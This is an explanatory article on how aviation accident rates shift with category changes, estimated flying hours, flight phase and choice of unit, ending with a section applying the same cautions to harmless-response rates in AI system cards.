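Aircraft type is the weakest of the three explanations on this evidence, because accident rates differ so much between people flying similar airplanes. The evidence is strongest for rules, and for the habits that good operators adopt without being required to, since commuter accident rates fell by almost 90 percent while the routes stayed short and low. The mission clearly affects which hazards a flight meets, and rules written for a particular hazard seem to reduce that hazard. Nobody can say what percentage of the gap each explains, partly because their effects multiply. For example, a weather rule saves more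 lives where the weather is worse.

For the same reason, an aircraft's accident record at an airline says little about how it will do elsewhere. The rate of any one kind of accident is the product of two numbers:

accidents per flight = (how often a flight meets the hazard) × (chance of an accident when it does)

An airline's accident record combines how often its flights meet a hazard with how likely each encounter is to cause an accident. Suppose, with invented figures, that an airline's rules and choice of airports mean that one flight in 10,000 ends with a landing in poor visibility without electronic guidance. After 5 million flights without an accident, the usual upper limit on the accident rate is 3 divided by 5 million, or 0.6 per million flights. Only 500 of those flights ended with such a landing, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of 3 in 500 for the risk of each one.

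Suppose a charter company buys the same model and makes that kind of landing on one flight in 50. The airline's record is consistent with as many as 120 accidents per million charter flights from this hazard alone, 200 times the upper limit for the airline's own flights. The real risk may be far lower, but the 5 million safe flights can't show that, because very few included the dangerous landing.

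Part of an airplane's airline record still applies after the airline sells it. The rate of engine failure, for example, depends largely on the engine, as long as the new owner maintains it as well and uses it as gently. But mechanical faults account for a minority of accidents in private flying. AOPA classed 187 of the 929 accidents to non-commercial airplanes in 2023 as mechanical and 651 as pilot-related. The airline record also reflects the airline's crews, dispatchers and limits, which the buyer doesn't get with the airplane and would have to reproduce. SkyWest Charter tried to do this by promising to follow airline practices on its 30-seat jets. The jets' airline record is relevant to those flights only as far as the company keeps that promise and flies to similar airports in similar weather.

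## How rates change when categories are redrawn or flying hours re-estimated

Accident rates can change sharply while the flying stays the same, because regulators move flights between categories or the FAA revises its estimate of hours flown. The largest such change in US statistics came on 20 March 1997, when scheduled airplanes with 10 to 30 seats moved to Part 121, leaving only smaller aircraft in the commuter category.

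### The commuter rate before and after March 1997

The figures below are NTSB data from *Air Taxis Show Best Safety Gain Among U.S. Operators* (Darby, 2006). The last two rows add the categories together.

| Category | Year | Accidents | Fatal accidents | Flight hours | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 135 commuter | 1996 | 11 | 1 | 2,756,755 | 0.40 |
| Part 135 commuter | 1999 | 13 | 5 | 342,731 | 3.79 |
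| Part 121 | 1996 | 37 | 5 | 13,746,112 | 0.27 |
| Part 121 | 1999 | 51 | 2 | 17,555,208 | 0.29 |
| Both | 1996 | 48 | 6 | 16,502,867 | 0.29 |
| Both | 1999 | 64 | 7 | 17,897,939 | 0.36 |

The commuter rates come from dividing accidents by hours:

1996: 11 / 2,757,000 × 100,000 = 0.40

1999: 13 / 343,000 × 100,000 = 3.79

The accident rate for commuter carriers became 9.5 times as high because accidents rose by a factor of 1.18 while flying hours fell by a factor of 8.04. If the carriers had again had 11 accidents in 1999, their rate would still have reached 3.21.

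The change in the fatal accident rate looks even worse. In 1996 commuter carriers and Part 121 airlines had the same rate, 0.036 per 100,000 hours. In 1999 the commuter rate was 1.46, about 130 times the airlines' 0.011. A reader who missed the footnote about the 1997 rule could wrongly conclude that commuter flying had become far more dangerous in three years.

The commuter category had always included the small airplanes, but the 1996 rate pooled them with larger ones. If the small airplanes flew as many hours in 1996 as in 1999, the larger ones flew about seven eighths of the category's hours in 1996. The small airplanes' rate that year would then have been 3.21 if they had all 11 accidents, and it could have been far lower. The two commuter rates therefore give almost no evidence of whether flying in a nine-seat airplane became more dangerous. The 1997 rate of 1.63 doesn't help compare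 them, because it covers eleven weeks under the old category and the rest of the year under the new one.

The Part 121 rate rose by 8 percent, from 0.269 to 0.291. At the 1996 rate, the airlines would have had about 47 accidents in 1999 instead of 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their rate had also started rising before the larger commuter airplanes were added to the category. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data* gives it as 0.17 in 1994, 0.27 in 1995 and 0.28 in 1996, so the biggest jump came two years before the rule.

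The combined rate is the fairest comparison because moving airplanes between the two categories can't affect it. It rose by 23 percent, or about 12 more accidents than the 1996 rate would have produced. Chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in four. The accident rate per hour may therefore have risen somewhat, but it is nowhere near 9.5 times as high.

### How both rates can rise when no flight is more dangerous

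Suppose an airline category and a commuter category have the invented figures below, and regulators move the larger commuter airplanes into the airline category.

| | Flight hours | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines before the move | 9,000,000 | 18 | 0.20 |
| Commuters before the move | 1,000,000 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Larger commuter airplanes only | 800,000 | 4 | 0.50 |
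| Small commuter airplanes only | 200,000 | 8 | 4.00 |
| Airlines after the move | 9,800,000 | 22 | 0.22 |
| Commuters after the move | 200,000 | 8 | 4.00 |
| Both categories, before and after | 10,000,000 | 30 | 0.30 |

Both categories now have higher accident rates, although every airplane flies as it did before. The larger commuter airplanes were safer than the average commuter flight but more dangerous than the average airline flight, so moving them raised both rates. This happens whenever the rate of the flights that move lies between the rates of the two categories. Statisticians call it the Will Rogers phenomenon, after a joke attributed to the American comedian about migrants who raised the average intelligence of both the state they left and the state they moved to.

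The real figures clearly show the effect on the commuter rate, but moving the larger airplanes probably didn't raise the Part 121 rate. If the small airplanes flew as much in 1996 as in 1999, as assumed earlier, the larger ones flew about 2.4 million hours in 1996. At the airlines' 1996 rate, that many hours would produce 6.5 accidents. The move would therefore have raised the Part 121 rate only if the larger airplanes had at least seven of the 11 commuter accidents in 1996. The published tables don't split the 11 by size of airplane.

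The later record of the small airplanes suggests that the larger ones had fewer than seven of the 11 accidents in 1996. From 1998 to 2005 the commuter category averaged 2.3 accidents per 100,000 hours, or about eight a year at 1999's flying hours. That would leave about three of the 1996 accidents for the larger airplanes. In that case they had a lower rate than the airlines they joined, and the move slightly lowered the Part 121 rate. Even if all 11 accidents had involved the larger airplanes, the move would have raised the Part 121 rate only from 0.27 to 0.30.

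Moving the larger commuter airplanes into Part 121 can't have raised its accident rate per departure. Their flights were short, so they made about 2.8 million departures in 1996. Eleven accidents would give them a rate of 0.39 per 100,000 departures, still below the airlines' 0.45.

In February 2002 the FAA ruled that a Part 135 flight with no paying passengers aboard is nonscheduled, even if it belongs to a commuter operation. The NTSB has applied this to accidents since 2002 but left 36 accidents from 1983–2001, about two a year, in the commuter category. Nine of the 36 were fatal. Two accidents change a rate based on 343,000 commuter hours by about 0.6 per 100,000 hours, but change one based on three million on-demand hours by less than 0.1. General aviation had a smaller change in April 1995, when a law began requiring the NTSB to investigate every accident involving public-use aircraft,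 which are those doing government work. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics estimates that this added about 1.75 percent to the general aviation count.

### Flying hours that changed after publication

The flying hours used to calculate accident rates are often revised after publication, while the accident counts stay almost the same. The table compares early figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, Darby, Claims Journal (2005) and the Flight Safety Foundation with later ones from the bureau, the NTSB and the FAA. Hours marked "about" are the accident count divided by the published rate.

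| Category and year | Accidents, early and later | Hours, early and later | Rate per 100,000 hours, early and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter, 1999, all accidents | 13, 13 | 269,000, 343,000 | 4.83, 3.79 |
| On-demand, 2005, fatal | 11, 11 | about 3.3 million, 3.8 million | 0.34, 0.29 |
| General aviation, 2004, fatal | 312, 314 | about 26.0 million, 24.9 million | 1.20, 1.26 |
| General aviation, fiscal 2017, fatal | 209, 209 | about 24.9 million, about 25.2 million | 0.84, 0.83 |

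The revisions were larger in the small categories. The estimate of commuter hours for 1999 rose by 27 percent, even though commuter carriers must report their flying to the government. According to the NTSB, the bureau combines their reports with those for the airlines' scheduled flights, and the FAA then has to work out the commuter share.

The FAA has also changed how it estimates on-demand hours. In 2002 it revised the series back to 1992, and in 2003 it revised 1999–2002 again. The bureau's rate for on-demand accidents fell from 3.93 in 1991 to 2.67 in 1992, the first year of the revised series. Accidents fell 14 percent, but most of the drop in the rate came from a 27 percent rise in hours. Hours fell back in 1993, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from the new method.

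### How the FAA estimates private and charter flying

Private pilots and most charter companies don't have to report their hours. The FAA asks them once a year in a voluntary survey, which NATA's *FAA Survey Measures Safety, Determines Funding, and Informs the Impact of Aviation* (2026) calls the only source of information on general aviation hours. NATA is a trade association for aviation businesses. The FAA's *Methodology for the 2023 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey* describes the steps:

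1. The FAA takes its register of civil aircraft, which had 293,465 entries, and removes airliners, drones, destroyed aircraft and expired registrations. That left 274,666.
2. It selects 85,062 of them. These include every helicopter, turbine airplane and on-demand aircraft, and everything registered in Alaska or manufactured in the past five years. It samples the others at random, including about one in seven single-engine piston airplanes with four or more seats.
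3. It asks the owners how many hours each aircraft flew and for what purpose. In the 2023 survey, 37.1 percent responded.
4. It scales the answers up to the whole fleet, separately for each combination of aircraft type, region, Part 135 status and recent manufacture.

Suppose a group contains 1,000 aircraft, the FAA samples 200 of them and 80 owners reply. Each reply gets a weight of (1,000 / 200) × (200 / 80) = 12.5. If the 80 aircraft flew 8,000 hours in total, the FAA estimates that the whole group flew 8,000 × 12.5 = 100,000 hours.

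The FAA can calculate how much error sampling causes. It estimates that twin-engine piston airplanes with up to six seats flew 1,134,666 hours in 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1,036,812 to 1,232,520. If these airplanes had 20 fatal accidents that year, the rate could range from 1.6 to 1.9 per 100,000 hours because of this uncertainty alone.

Owners who don't reply are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how much they flew. The weights treat them as flying as much as those who replied. If they flew only half as much, the FAA's estimate would be nearly 1.5 times the true number of hours, and the published accident rate would be about a third too low. The FAA telephoned non-respondents in several years to correct for this. It stopped in 2000 because the correction varied too much, according to the FAA's *Methodology for the 2012 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey*.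 The FAA also says its total flying hours for 2023 are too low, because three federal agencies supplied only partial data.

Errors in estimated hours matter most when the accident count barely changes. Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the fatal accident rate for private flying fell below 1 per 100,000 hours in 2016, even though deaths rose slightly, because estimated flying had increased. Estimated crop-spraying hours fell by 14 percent from 2023 to 2024, according to the NAAA. If hours had stayed at the 2023 estimate, the 13 fatal accidents in 2024 would give a rate of 1.17 instead of 1.37. Some of the drop in hours may be real, but some could be survey error.

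### The missing hours for 2011

The FAA never published survey estimates for 2011, and its documents describe the circumstances but do not fully explain why. Until October 2010, aircraft owners did not have to renew their registrations, so the register included many aircraft that no longer flew. The FAA then began canceling registrations that owners did not renew. From 2010 to 2012, the number of aircraft eligible for the survey fell 7.4 percent, from 304,334 to 281,804, mainly because of the rule change. A different contractor also ran the 2011 survey. The FAA said it was working on "re-calibration" and expected to publish the 2011 data later. Its *Methodology for the 2014 General Aviation and Part 135 Activity Survey* states that the 2011 estimates will not be available and refers readers to the agency's forecasts.

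The Bureau of Transportation Statistics gives accident counts for on-demand flying in 2011 but no rates. There were 16 fatal accidents that year, compared with six in 2010 and eight in 2012. If operators flew between 3.1 and 3.5 million hours, as they did in the years on either side, the fatal accident rate was 0.45 to 0.51 per 100,000 flight hours, the highest between 2009 and 2014. Claims that a later rate was the highest since 2008, such as AVweb's about 2019, therefore leave out a year that may have been worse.

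The NTSB's preliminary table gave a fatal accident rate of 1.17 for general aviation in 2011, based on the FAA's estimate of 22.5 million flying hours. No final survey ever confirmed that estimate, so the rate is less reliable than those for other years.

Transport Canada's *Canadian Privately-Registered Aircraft (CRA) Accident Rates for Aircraft Operating Under CARs* gives no accident rates for 2022, 2023 or 2024 because the government has no figures for hours flown in those years.

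### What the NTSB found about charter hours

The NTSB's 2024 review of Part 135 flying includes a direct check on the FAA survey's estimates of flying hours. Air ambulance helicopter operators have had to report their hours to the FAA since 2015, and the FAA still estimates the same hours from the survey.

| Air ambulance helicopters | Accidents | Reported hours | Survey hours | Rate from reported hours | Rate from survey hours |
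|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5 | 500,691 | 703,464 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 2022 | 11 | 518,251 | 679,997 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The FAA survey's estimate of helicopter flying hours was 40 percent higher than the total from operators' reports in 2021 and 31 percent higher in 2022. The FAA asks about every helicopter, so random sampling can't explain the gap. The survey would overstate hours if non-respondents flew less than respondents, but operators could also be underreporting theirs. The NTSB says only that there may be problems with the survey, the reports, or both.

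No similar check exists for most other charter flying. If the survey overstates all on-demand hours by a third, the true accident rate is a third higher than the published one. Two years of data from one specialized activity are too little to assume this, but they show that an error of that size is possible.

The NTSB also found five accidents that probably involved operators with a single pilot or a single captain, but it could not calculate a rate because the survey doesn't separate those operators' hours.

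The NTSB asked for compulsory reporting several times between 1972 and 2003. The FAA said it needed to consult the industry and look at the costs, but never told the NTSB what came of this. By 2011 it had neither acted nor said it would. The NTSB still thinks that compulsory reporting is the best solution and that it would be a light burden, because operators already have to keep the records. Its 2024 recommendation also allows for a better survey instead.

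### Two general aviation rates for 2024

The National Safety Council, using NTSB data, puts the 2024 fatal accident rate for general aviation at 0.721 per 100,000 hours, 6 percent higher than the FAA's 0.68.

The FAA's fiscal year and the council's calendar year share nine months, so any difference in accident counts due to the dates must come from the last quarters of 2023 and 2024.

The FAA also had to estimate the hours before it had survey data for 2024. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a partnership between the FAA and the industry, published the 0.68 rate in its *FlySafe Flyer* (2024) in the fall of 2024. Vertical Aviation International's *FAA seeks responses for 2024 General Aviation Survey* (2025) shows that the FAA was still collecting responses in late April 2025. The FAA counted 195 fatal accidents, so a rate of 0.68 implies 28.7 million hours. The rate would be 0.721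 if the true figure were 27.0 million hours, or if there had been about 12 more fatal accidents in 28.7 million hours. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

The FAA counts 337 deaths in general aviation in fiscal 2024, more than the 321 the council counts in all US civil aviation in calendar 2024. Either the last quarter of 2023 was much deadlier than the last quarter of 2024, or the two organizations count different flights. The FAA also reports a lower accident rate than the council, despite its higher death count.

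A gap of 6 percent doesn't matter when comparing private flying with the airlines, whose rate is about a hundred times lower, but it can reverse a trend. The FAA's rate for fiscal 2023 was 0.71. Safety improved in 2024 if that year's rate was 0.68, as the FAA estimates, but got slightly worse if it was the council's 0.721.

AOPA's rate of 0.65 for calendar 2023 is also below the FAA's 0.71 for fiscal 2023. Both rates use about 28 million flight hours, so the gap comes mainly from the number of fatal accidents, which was 186 in AOPA's count and 200 in the FAA's.

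*General Aviation Fatal Accident Rate Drops So Far in 2026* (General Aviation News, 2026) gives an estimated rate of 0.52 for fiscal 2026 as of 24 August, against a target of 0.91. This estimate is also uncertain, because the survey that began in March 2026 covers 2025 and the hours since January are projections. If true hours were 10 percent lower than estimated, the rate would be about 0.58, still lower than in any full year since the FAA began tracking it in 2009.

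### What to check before comparing two rates

- Read the footnotes for a change in the category between the two years. If there is one, add together the categories that exchanged flights and compare the combined rates.
- Use the same edition of the same table for both years.
- Divide the accidents by the hours yourself. The bureau's airline table prints a rate of 0.0059 for all Part 121 accidents in 1998, which is actually the fatal accident rate. Its own count of 50 accidents in 16.8 million hours gives 0.30.
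- See whether the accidents or the hours changed more. If it was mostly the hours, find out whether operators reported them or the FAA estimated them.
- Check that both rates use the same unit, the same kind of year and the same events. Boeing, for example, leaves out crashes whose cause investigators have not determined.
- Compare the gap with what chance alone could produce, and then allow for error in the hours as well.

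## Flight phase, and whether to count by the hour or by the flight

Dividing the same accidents by flight hours instead of departures can change a comparison of two kinds of flying by a factor of three or more. Most fatal airliner accidents happen in the few minutes around takeoff and landing. A half-hour flight and a fourteen-hour flight each have one takeoff and one landing, so an accident rate per hour looks better when flights are longer.

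### Fatal jet accidents by phase

Boeing sorts the 31 fatal accidents in its 2016–2025 count by phase and estimates how much of a 1.5-hour flight each phase takes. It splits the standard list's "en route" phase into climb, cruise and descent, and its approach phase into initial and final parts. The minutes are calculated from Boeing's percentages.

| Phase | Share of flight time | Minutes of a 90-minute flight | Fatal accidents | Share of fatal accidents | Deaths on board | Share of deaths on board |
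|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, loading, parked, under tow | not included | – | 2 | 6% | 0 | 0% |
| Takeoff | 1% | 0.9 | 5 | 16% | 177 | 16% |
| Initial climb | 1% | 0.9 | 2 | 6% | 17 | 2% |
| Climb with flaps up | 14% | 12.6 | 3 | 10% | 347 | 31% |
| Cruise | 57% | 51.3 | 3 | 10% | 68 | 6% |
| Descent | 11% | 9.9 | 1 | 3% | 71 | 6% |
| Initial approach | 12% | 10.8 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Final approach | 3% | 2.7 | 4 | 13% | 165 | 15% |
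| Landing | 1% | 0.9 | 11 | 35% | 270 | 24% |

Dividing each phase's share of fatal accidents by its share of time gives a measure of danger per minute:

landing: 35 / 1 = 35

cruise: 10 / 57 = 0.175

On these figures, a minute of landing was about 200 times as dangerous as a minute of cruise.

That ratio is much less precise than it looks, because it rests on 11 accidents at landing and three in cruise. If accidents happen independently, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 55 to 1,200. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since a landing share listed as 1 percent could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. Landing could therefore take between 27 and 81 seconds, which would put the ratio between about 140 and 420.

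The ratio also depends on the assumed flight length. In 2025 the jets in Boeing's count flew 78.3 million hours in 33.1 million departures, or about 2.4 hours per flight. If all the time beyond the assumed length is cruise, cruise takes 103 minutes instead of 51, and the ratio doubles to about 420.

Boeing also doesn't always list an accident under the phase in which the trouble began. In December 2025 an Aerosucre 727 lost the use of its left main landing gear after takeoff and had to come back down, and Boeing lists the accident under landing. A TUI 737 hit swans while climbing, and Boeing lists that accident under cruise. Nobody was hurt in either accident, so neither affects the table, but Boeing makes the same kind of judgment when it classifies fatal accidents. Moving one accident from cruise to climb would raise the ratio from 200 to about 300.

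Combining several phases gives a steadier figure. Takeoff, initial climb, final approach and landing together take 6 percent of the time in the air, or about five and a half minutes, and had 22 of the 31 fatal accidents. The other 94 percent had seven. Fatal accidents were therefore about 50 times as frequent per minute in those four phases as in the rest of the flight. Allowing for chance, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 20 to 140. Airbus' *Accidents by Flight Phase*, which covers 2005–2025, likewise finds that most accidents happened during takeoff, approach and landing.

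Splitting the 31 accidents by region makes the pattern unreliable. Asia-Pacific and European operators each had eight fatal accidents, four of them at landing. Operators in North America, Central America and the Caribbean also had eight, but three were at takeoff and only one at landing.

Counting deaths instead of accidents changes the ranking. Three accidents during the climb with flaps up killed 347 people on board, more than the 11 landing accidents, which killed 270. In many landing accidents most people survive, because the airplane is already slowing down. In October 2025 a cargo 747 veered off a runway in Hong Kong and hit a ground vehicle, killing two people outside the airplane but none of the four on board.

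Including Air India Flight 171, which Boeing leaves out, would also change these shares. If the crash were counted under takeoff or initial climb, those two phases would have eight of 32 fatal accidents instead of seven of 31. Their share of deaths on board would rise from 17 percent to 32 percent.

### Why the hazards differ

According to *Further Improving General Aviation Flight Safety* (Huang, 2020), the airplane's configuration (such as the position of its flaps and landing gear), its surroundings and the crew's workload change from phase to phase. The causes of accidents may therefore change too.

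During approach and landing, a crew has to navigate precisely, change the configuration several times and talk to air traffic control, often in crowded airspace and sometimes in bad weather. Airbus says this workload makes an unexpected event more likely to develop into an accident. The airplane is also low and slow, so the crew has little time or height to recover. At cruising altitude, the crew has several miles of height and usually many minutes to deal with the same problem.

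The 36 accidents on Boeing's list for 2025, nearly all nonfatal, show how hazards differ by phase of flight. Sixteen happened at landing, and ten of those were tail strikes. Six are listed under cruise, including damage from hail, a collision with an object, and two cases in which someone was seriously injured when the crew responded to a collision warning. Eight happened while the airplane was parked, mostly because of ground vehicles, other aircraft or fire. One of the two takeoff accidents was the UPS crash in Louisville, where the left engine separated from the wing just after the nose lifted.

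### Private flying has a different pattern

Landing is also the most common phase for accidents in small private airplanes, but those accidents rarely kill anyone. AOPA counted 929 non-commercial airplane accidents in 2023, of which 329, or 35 percent, happened during landing. Only two of the 329 were fatal, according to AVweb's *GA Accident Rates Fall, Flights Increase*. The leading cause was loss of control on the ground, in which the airplane typically swerves or runs off the runway. Small airplanes land much more slowly than jets, so they have far less energy that could injure the people inside.

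| Non-commercial airplanes, 2023 | Accidents | Share of all 929 |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 329 | 35% |
| Takeoff and climb | 223 | 24% |
| En route | 163 | 18% |
| Descent and approach | 111 | 12% |
| Maneuvering | 64 | 7% |

Most of the remaining accidents happened before takeoff, during taxi or in phases that AOPA could not determine.

Maneuvering is much more dangerous than its share of accidents suggests. Of the 64 maneuvering accidents, 28 (44 percent) were fatal, accounting for 18 percent of all fatal accidents to these airplanes. Airliners almost never do the low turning and circling that leads to these crashes. FAA's *Maneuvering Flight* puts maneuvering's share of fatal general aviation accidents higher, at more than 25 percent. Its figure includes stalls and spins in the traffic pattern (the circuit pilots fly around an airport before landing), some of which AOPA may classify under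 approach or takeoff.

Engine failure was the most common cause of en route accidents. An airliner that loses one engine can usually fly on to a runway, but a single-engine airplane has to land wherever it can, so the same failure is much more likely to become an accident.

Boeing's phase percentages can't be applied to private flying, even though 35 percent appears in both tables. Landings accounted for 35 percent of the *fatal* accidents for Boeing's jets, but about 1 percent (2 of 156) for private airplanes.

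### How the NTSB changed the way it records phase

US accident figures by flight phase are not directly comparable before and after about 2008. Earlier data use the phase in which the problem first occurred, while data after 2008 use the phase of the defining event, according to the notes to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *U.S. Commuter Air Carrier Fatal Accidents by Defining Event of Operation*.

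Suppose an airplane collects ice in cruise and stalls during its approach. This would count as a cruise accident under the old method, but as an approach accident under the new one if investigators chose the stall as the defining event. Cruise accidents could therefore become rarer in the statistics without any change in how safely people fly.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics lists 42 fatal commuter accidents from 1990 to 2004. Sixteen began during approach, descent or landing, and ten, or 24 percent, began in cruise. That is more than twice the cruise share in Boeing's table. Commuter airplanes fly lower and meet more weather, which could explain some of the difference. The method of recording could also explain some of it, as could chance, since there were only ten cruise accidents.

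The boundaries between phases can also change. ICAO's code list has a category for airplanes that descend out of control during takeoff. It used to extend to 1,500 feet and now stops at 1,000, so a loss of control at 1,200 feet would belong to a different category today.

### What safety agencies do with phase data

Phase data help agencies decide where to look for improvements. Boeing says most safety improvements of the past few decades have focused on taxi, climb, approach and landing. The Flight Safety Foundation has a Go-Around Project, on abandoning a landing and climbing away to try again, and a global action plan to prevent runway excursions, in which airplanes run off the runway.

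The NTSB charts phase of flight separately for airlines, commuter carriers, on-demand airplanes, on-demand helicopters and general aviation, which avoids mixing the different patterns described above. In May 2026 it added investigators' findings to a public dashboard that already covered phases (NTSB, 2026). Users can now filter by phase and see which causes investigators identified.

Some of the resulting advice is specific. In March 2023 the NTSB issued a safety alert about circling approaches, in which a pilot approaches one runway and then maneuvers by sight to land on another. According to NBAA's account of the alert, there had been ten fatal accidents involving such approaches since 2008. In one, at Truckee, California, the crew had accepted an approach they hadn't planned for. The NTSB said they could have asked for the original approach, briefed the new one properly or abandoned the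 attempt. We can't calculate a rate from those ten accidents without knowing how many circling approaches pilots fly.

Shares by phase can't show whether a landing program has worked, because they always add up to 100 percent. If every phase became twice as safe, landing would still account for 35 percent of fatal accidents. The number of fatal landing accidents per departure is a better test. Boeing counted 306 accidents of all kinds in the decade, or 1.07 per million departures, so there were about 286 million departures. That makes one fatal landing accident per 26 million departures, a rate that should fall if landings become safer.

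### Why a rate per hour flatters long flights

Let *f* be the risk of a fatal accident that comes with every flight regardless of its length, *c* the risk of each hour in cruise, and *T* the number of hours in cruise. On Boeing's estimate, the phases other than cruise take about 0.65 hours. Then:

risk per flight = f + cT

risk per hour = (f + cT) / (T + 0.65)

Boeing's data give rough values for *f* and *c*. In about 286 million flights, 28 fatal accidents happened outside cruise, so *f* is about 0.098 per million flights. Three happened in cruise, so at 51 minutes of cruise per flight, *c* is about 0.012 per million hours.

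| Length of flight | Fatal accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 hours | 0.21 | 0.02 |

A ten-hour flight has about twice the risk of a one-hour flight, but only about a fifth of the risk per hour. The exact figures are uncertain because *c* depends on only three accidents. If flights in that decade averaged closer to 2.4 hours, *c* would be about half as large, and the long flight would have about one and a half times the risk of the short one, but still a lower risk per hour.

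Boeing calculates accident rates per departure because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with flight hours, airplanes in service or passenger-miles. *Nothing Doing* (Darby, 2011) also describes hours as the less significant measure.

The unit can also affect trends. Between 1980 and 1996, US commuter airlines improved about eightfold per hour but only sevenfold per departure, because the average flight lengthened from about 40 minutes to 47. Boeing notes that the gap between total hours and total departures for the world's jets has also widened over the past 20 years, so a worldwide rate per hour would fall somewhat even if each flight stayed equally risky.

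### Airlines and commuters in 2011

The Flight Safety Foundation's figures for 2011 show how much the unit can matter. Scheduled airlines had 28 accidents that year and commuter carriers had four, none of them fatal.

| 2011 | Accidents per 100,000 departures | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Average flight (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled airlines | 0.314 | 0.162 | 1.94 hours |
| Commuter carriers | 0.714 | 1.303 | 0.55 hours (33 minutes) |
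| Commuter rate divided by airline rate | 2.3 | 8.0 | |

The average length of a flight comes from dividing the rate per departure by the rate per hour. The accidents cancel out, leaving hours per departure:

airlines: 0.314 / 0.162 = 1.94 hours

commuters: 0.714 / 1.303 = 0.55 hours

Airline flights were about 3.5 times as long, which accounts for the whole difference between the two comparisons (2.3 × 3.5 is roughly 8).

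The unit also affects how strong the evidence looks. At the airlines' rate per departure, the expected number of commuter accidents in 2011 would be 1.8, and chance would produce four or more about one year in ten. At the airlines' rate per hour, the expected number would be only 0.5, and chance would produce four or more less than once in 500 years. Someone using hours could therefore conclude from 2011 alone that commuter carriers were more dangerous, but would need more data to conclude this using departures.

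The longer record does support a real difference. From 2002 to 2010, commuter carriers averaged 0.800 accidents per 100,000 departures, based on about 40 accidents, while scheduled airlines averaged 0.288, a ratio of 2.8. The ratio varies widely from year to year. In Darby's figures, it was about 1.4 in 2009 and 3.7 in 2010.

Private flying probably compares worse with the airlines per hour than it would per flight, but nobody counts its departures. The fatal accident rate per hour in general aviation is about a hundred times the airlines' rate. If private airplanes made two takeoffs per hour and airliners made about one every two hours, the rate per takeoff would be about 25 times the airlines' rate. Two takeoffs per hour is an assumption, and training flights can make many more.

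### Risk per boarding and per mile

Neither hours nor departures give a passenger's chance of dying, so the best unit depends on the question.

| Question | Unit | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How many accidents should an operator expect from a given amount of flying time? | Flight hours | How many takeoffs and landings that time includes |
| How likely is an accident on this flight? | Departures | How many people are on board, and how many would survive |
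| How likely is someone with a boarding pass to die? | Passenger boardings | How far the flight goes |
| Is it safer to fly or drive a given distance? | Passenger-miles | That most of the risk of flying does not grow with distance |

Arnold Barnett, an MIT professor who studies airline safety, prefers deaths per passenger boarding. According to MIT News, he considers it the most "defensible" statistic because it gives the odds of dying for anyone with a boarding pass. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated one death per 13.7 million boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, compared with one per 7.9 million in the previous decade and one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. Their figures include deaths from deliberate attacks, which the NTSB's rates exclude. They analyzed deaths from Covid-19 caught on airplanes separately.

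Deaths per boarding depend on which airplane crashes. Suppose airlines make a million flights, half with 20 passengers and half with 180, and one airplane crashes with no survivors. The risk per flight is one in a million either way. The risk per boarding is one in 5 million if the airplane carried 20 passengers and about one in 560,000 if it carried 180. IATA's fatality risk avoids this by averaging over flights instead of passengers, but it gives a nearly empty airplane the same weight as a full one.

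One large crash can account for most of a low death rate. Barnett and Torra put countries into three groups by their airline safety records, and in 2018–2022 the two safest groups each had about one death per 80 million boardings. Of the 153 passengers who died in those two groups, 123 were on a China Eastern flight that crashed in 2022. Without that crash, the rate for the two groups together would have been about one per 400 million. The third group had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the safest, a gap that can't be seen in the worldwide figure.

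A passenger who changes planes takes off and lands twice, so two short flights carry nearly twice the risk of one flight covering the same distance. A rate per passenger-mile does not reflect this.

Rates per mile make flying look safest on the longest trips. At the worldwide average of one death per 13.7 million boardings, and the earlier round figure of one road death per 100 million miles, boarding a flight is about as risky as driving seven miles. Flying is then about 40 times as safe as driving for a 300-mile trip and about 400 times as safe for a 3,000-mile trip. This assumes that a flight's risk doesn't depend on its length, but Boeing's phase data suggest that a very long flight has up to twice the risk of a short one, so the advantage on the 3,000-mile trip could be closer to 200 times. The worldwide average also understates the advantage for someone flying in one of the safer groups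 of countries.

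## What published AI safety figures measure, and whether one can describe a whole system

AI developers also publish safety rates, but they divide failures by replies, tasks or attempted attacks, while aviation uses hours, departures or boardings. Most of the figures appear in system cards, the reports that companies release with a new model, and many come from tests that developers make deliberately hard. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, failed 16.9 percent of a hard test on violent content. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that the model produced such content in about one in 7,300 replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

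### What the newest system cards count

Anthropic's standard measure is the harmless response rate, the share of a model's replies that are harmless when testers send it single requests that break the company's usage policy. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports a slightly lower rate than for the earlier Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. The rate comes from a test set, so it doesn't depend on how often real users make such requests.

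The overall rate pools separate results, and the developer chooses how to weight them. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives 98.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, which is the plain average of 98.45 percent with standard thinking and 99.06 percent with extended thinking, in which the model reasons for longer before answering. The two modes count equally, even if people use one more than the other.

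Anthropic also changes the test questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78 percent, and the LessWrong commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* called the test saturated. Claude Mythos Preview later scored 97.84 percent, after Anthropic had added a category for illegal and controlled substances, according to *Section 8*, a second-hand summary of that model's card. Suppose a model has a harmless rate of 99.5 percent in each of nine equal-sized categories, and the developer adds a tenth of the same size on which it scores 90 percent. The overall rate drops to 98.55 percent even though the model hasn't changed, much as the commuter accident rate rose sharply when regulators redefined the category in 1997.

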